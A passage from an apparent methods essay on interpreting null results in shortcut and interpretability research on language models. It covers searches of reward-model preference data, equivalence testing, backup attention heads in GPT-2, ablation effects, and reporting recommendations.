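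Finding every cue that researchers planted shows only that a method can find cues of that kind. A method that found 59 out of 59 invented words might still miss word overlap.

### An empty search of preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava report a search of this sort that found nothing. They ran the discovery steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses. They treated the task as a choice between two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", and looked for surface patterns associated with either label.

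The number of statistically significant patterns varied greatly across the benchmark's six subsets. The Focus subset had 163, and its responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected. Math had only four and Factuality three. In Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidates was significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell whether Precise_IF has no surface signal or has a signal that their method can't express. UNMASK's code can count words or bullet points, but it can't capture topic, style or other semantic cues. If the preferred responses in Precise_IF simply sounded more confident, the search would probably have found nothing.

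The 95 failures also aren't independent evidence, since one language model proposed all the candidates. If the model never proposed the relevant pattern, we learn nothing about that pattern by rejecting the others.

Someone could resolve part of the uncertainty by planting a cue, such as bulleted lists, in some of the chosen responses in Precise_IF and running the search again. If UNMASK found the cue, a shortage of examples would be a less likely explanation for the original result. The dataset could still contain cues that can't be written as code. This part of the study involved no target model, so it couldn't have shown that any model used a cue.

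Sparse autoencoders have similar limits. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, note that they frequently return null results when researchers use them to look for spurious correlations in data unlike their training data. If a method often finds nothing under certain conditions, another null result under those conditions is weak evidence that nothing is there.

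Better methods can also overturn a null result. *Position* describes a study that tested the prediction that language models are more likely to memorise text they see later in training. The first experiments suggested that order made no difference, but later work with refined methods confirmed the prediction.

### A component that fails the label-tuned test

The same reasoning applies to a component whose top 16 examples don't all have the same correct label. By the earlier calculation, a heuristic that is right 70 per cent of the time fails the test with probability 0.997. The probability falls to 0.56 for a heuristic that is right 95 per cent of the time and 0.15 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

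Dividing these probabilities shows how strongly a failure favours one heuristic over another. It favours the 70 per cent heuristic over the 99 per cent one by 6.7 to 1, which is moderately strong evidence against a nearly perfect rule, but over the 95 per cent one by only 1.8 to 1. So a researcher who sees a component fail can doubt that its rule is almost always right, but can't say much about whether the rule is good or mediocre.

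Failure is even weaker evidence about whether the component is genuine, that is, whether it reflects some rule the model uses. With two equally common labels, a meaningless component almost always fails, but a genuine heuristic that is right 90 per cent of the time also fails 81 per cent of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a failure would lower the probability that the component is a genuine heuristic from 50 to 45 per cent.

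A component can also fail because the decomposition is too coarse. Matena and Raffel count "LnP-tuned" components, whose top 16 examples share a correct label but don't all receive the same prediction from the model. They regard these as the clearest sign of genuine factors that compete with others. When they divided a model's behaviour on requests with 151 possible intents into 32 components, none were LnP-tuned. With 512 components, 13.7 per cent were. A broad component might cover several related intents and fail until a finer decomposition splits it up.

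Matena and Raffel leave out components with fewer than 16 examples, so a component may be missing from a list of label-tuned ones because it wasn't tested rather than because it failed.

### No significant effect and a small effect

When researchers edit a cue out of some examples and the average change in the prediction isn't statistically significant, the effect may be small, or the data may be too few or too variable to reveal it. In either case, researchers often report that the model doesn't use the cue. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to distinguish the two cases.

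*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can show that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test instead checks whether the effect is too small to matter, so researchers must first decide how large an effect would matter. If they choose 3 percentage points, they run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that removing the cue lowers the probability by at least 3 points and one of the hypothesis that it raises the probability by at least 3 points. If they can reject both at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the average effect is smaller than 3 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

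For example, an average drop of 1 point with an interval from −6 to +4 is inconclusive. The same drop with an interval from −1.8 to −0.2 is statistically significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard. Tomek and colleagues and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, both expect the researcher to choose and justify the limits. Lakens recommends setting them in advance.

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to three cues for contradiction that BERT exploits. They report that removing each cue had an effect of less than 3 points, and that the 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero in all three training runs. An interval that includes zero could still extend well beyond 3 points, so these results aren't enough to show that the effects are small.

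Their test statistics from one run indicate what more is needed. The $t$-statistic is the average effect divided by its standard error, so it shows how wide the interval is relative to the average. The last column, calculated from these statistics, gives the largest average drop for which the 90 per cent interval would stay within 3 points.

| Cue | Edited pairs | $t$ | $p$ | Average drop must be below |
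|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word such as "there" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 78 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 0.2 points |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 75 | −1.67 | 0.10 | 1.5 points |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | 47 | −1.38 | 0.17 | 1.4 points |

For the cue involving "and" or "but", the 90 per cent interval runs from about zero to twice the average drop. "Less than 3 points" could mean an average drop of 1 point, which would be good evidence of a small effect, or 2.5 points, which wouldn't be, because the interval would extend to about 5 points.

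A high $p$-value can come from very noisy data, so the cue with $p = 0.91$ is not necessarily the most reassuring. Its standard error is about nine times its average effect. If the average drop were 0.5 points, the interval would run from a drop of 8 points to a rise of 7.

Some other evidence suggests that RoBERTa relies less on these cues. The same edited pairs lowered BERT's probability by 7 to 10 points on average, so they can reveal an effect of that size. However, comparing the two models' drops pair by pair would be a better way to show that they differ than noting that only one model's drop was statistically significant.

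A tenth cue, which combines words such as "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, is a clearer problem. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the cues that UNMASK confirmed. Yet Ravuru and Srivastava classify it as not exploited because the result wasn't significant. They had only 27 edited pairs, and they calculate that the test had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. The result is consistent with BERT not using the cue, as they say, but also with substantial use, since the reported figures imply a 90 per cent interval from a drop of about 15 points to roughly zero.

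If the data stayed this variable, it would take about 170 pairs to show that the effect was within 3 points, even if the average came out at exactly zero.

Equivalence tests can also miss a cue that matters in only a few examples, because they test the average effect. If removing a cue lowered a classifier's probability by 50 percentage points in one example in twenty and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be 2.5 points. With enough data, the cue would pass as negligible. Researchers should therefore look at the largest drops as well.

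A small effect from an edit is also only as informative as the edit, as the earlier sentiment experiment showed.

### When other components hide the effect

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if either of two components detects a certain actor's name. Disabling only one component doesn't change the label, although disabling both would remove the shortcut.

Something similar happens in GPT-2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studies how the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

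Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, main heads already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, main heads present}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. In the example with two name detectors, the second component has no effect while the first is present and a large effect once it has gone, so it gets a high score. An irrelevant component gets zero.

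This method scored a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, but only when Gong and colleagues removed the right heads first. With 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage at similar depths in the network, the figure fell to 40 per cent, no better than guessing. Researchers therefore need to know at least one of the components involved to find a redundant shortcut this way.

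Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for such compensation. They argue that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, and that some of them oppose the main component. When the main component's signal disappears, this opposition fades, so the output changes less than it otherwise would.

Their main experiments use four language models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the difference between the scores for the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues change these neurons' activations gradually and measure the strength of the remaining signal, $\lambda$. A value of 1 is normal, 0 means that the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component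 $r$ is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. These components were selected for their links to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model.

A component can be involved in a prediction but appear irrelevant. In the equation, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the component's net contribution in the intact model is zero.

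How researchers disable a component also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint, 4, is neutral. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, replacing its activation on the true statement with that average leaves half the signal ($\lambda = 0.5$). Setting the activation to zero instead reverses the signal and doubles it ($\lambda = -2$). Researchers call both procedures ablation, but a small effect would mean something different in each case.

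If the backups are completely dormant, researchers can find them only by removing the main components first. If the backups are already opposing the main components, gradual changes should reveal them, and the model's weights may provide clues. In all four models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a component's response correlated with how closely its input weights matched the main neuron's output.

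### Several negatives with the same blind spot

Adding more tests can make up for a weak one if their errors are independent. For example, three negative results from searches that each have a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.9 would then lower the probability of a shortcut from 40 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

Now suppose that one shortcut in five is undetectable by all three methods, and that each method finds about 94 per cent of the rest. Each method's sensitivity is still 0.75, so testing the methods one at a time would give the same results as before. But three negative results now leave the probability of a shortcut at 15 per cent, compared with 16 per cent after one. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the undetectable shortcuts, and more searches of the same kind can't reduce it.

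Gong and colleagues prove that any score has this kind of blind spot if it depends only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone from the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match on all three, so every such score must rate them equally. In their experiment on GPT-2, four such scores ranked a backup above another head only 58 to 67 per cent of the time. If all four had rated a head as unimportant, their agreement would have added little to the evidence from one.

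Shared blind spots can be much simpler. No heatmap method can highlight a hospital's tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one. Testing the classifier on scans from another hospital would be more useful than trying another heatmap method, because if that test missed a shortcut, it would probably do so for a different reason.

### What to report

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. It adds that if an event never occurs in $n$ cases, and $n$ is more than 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$.

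Suppose a reviewer reads the top examples of 100 components chosen at random from 512 and marks none as a shortcut. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per cent on the share of components this reviewer would mark. If the reviewer recognises only half of all shortcut components, the upper limit on the share that are shortcuts is about 6 per cent, or about 30 of the 512. A reader can't work out these limits from a report that says only that the reviewer "found no shortcuts".

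A report of a negative result should therefore include:

- the component, cue or kind of shortcut that the researchers tested for, and on which examples;
- what they put in place of the component or cue, and whether they also removed possible backups;
- the average effect with its 90 per cent interval, the number of examples, and the smallest effect that would matter, with a reason for choosing it;
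- how many cues they planted to check the method, how many of those the model learned and how many the method found, along with its false alarms on models without a planted cue;
- the kinds of shortcut that the method can't detect, and whether the other tests they cite have the same limitation.

A report of a negative result for an edited cue can be short, as in this example with invented figures: "We removed negation from 200 contradiction pairs. The probability of 'contradiction' fell by 0.8 points on average (90 per cent interval: a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.5), which is within the 3-point limit we set beforehand. The largest fall was 9 points. We did not test for word overlap."
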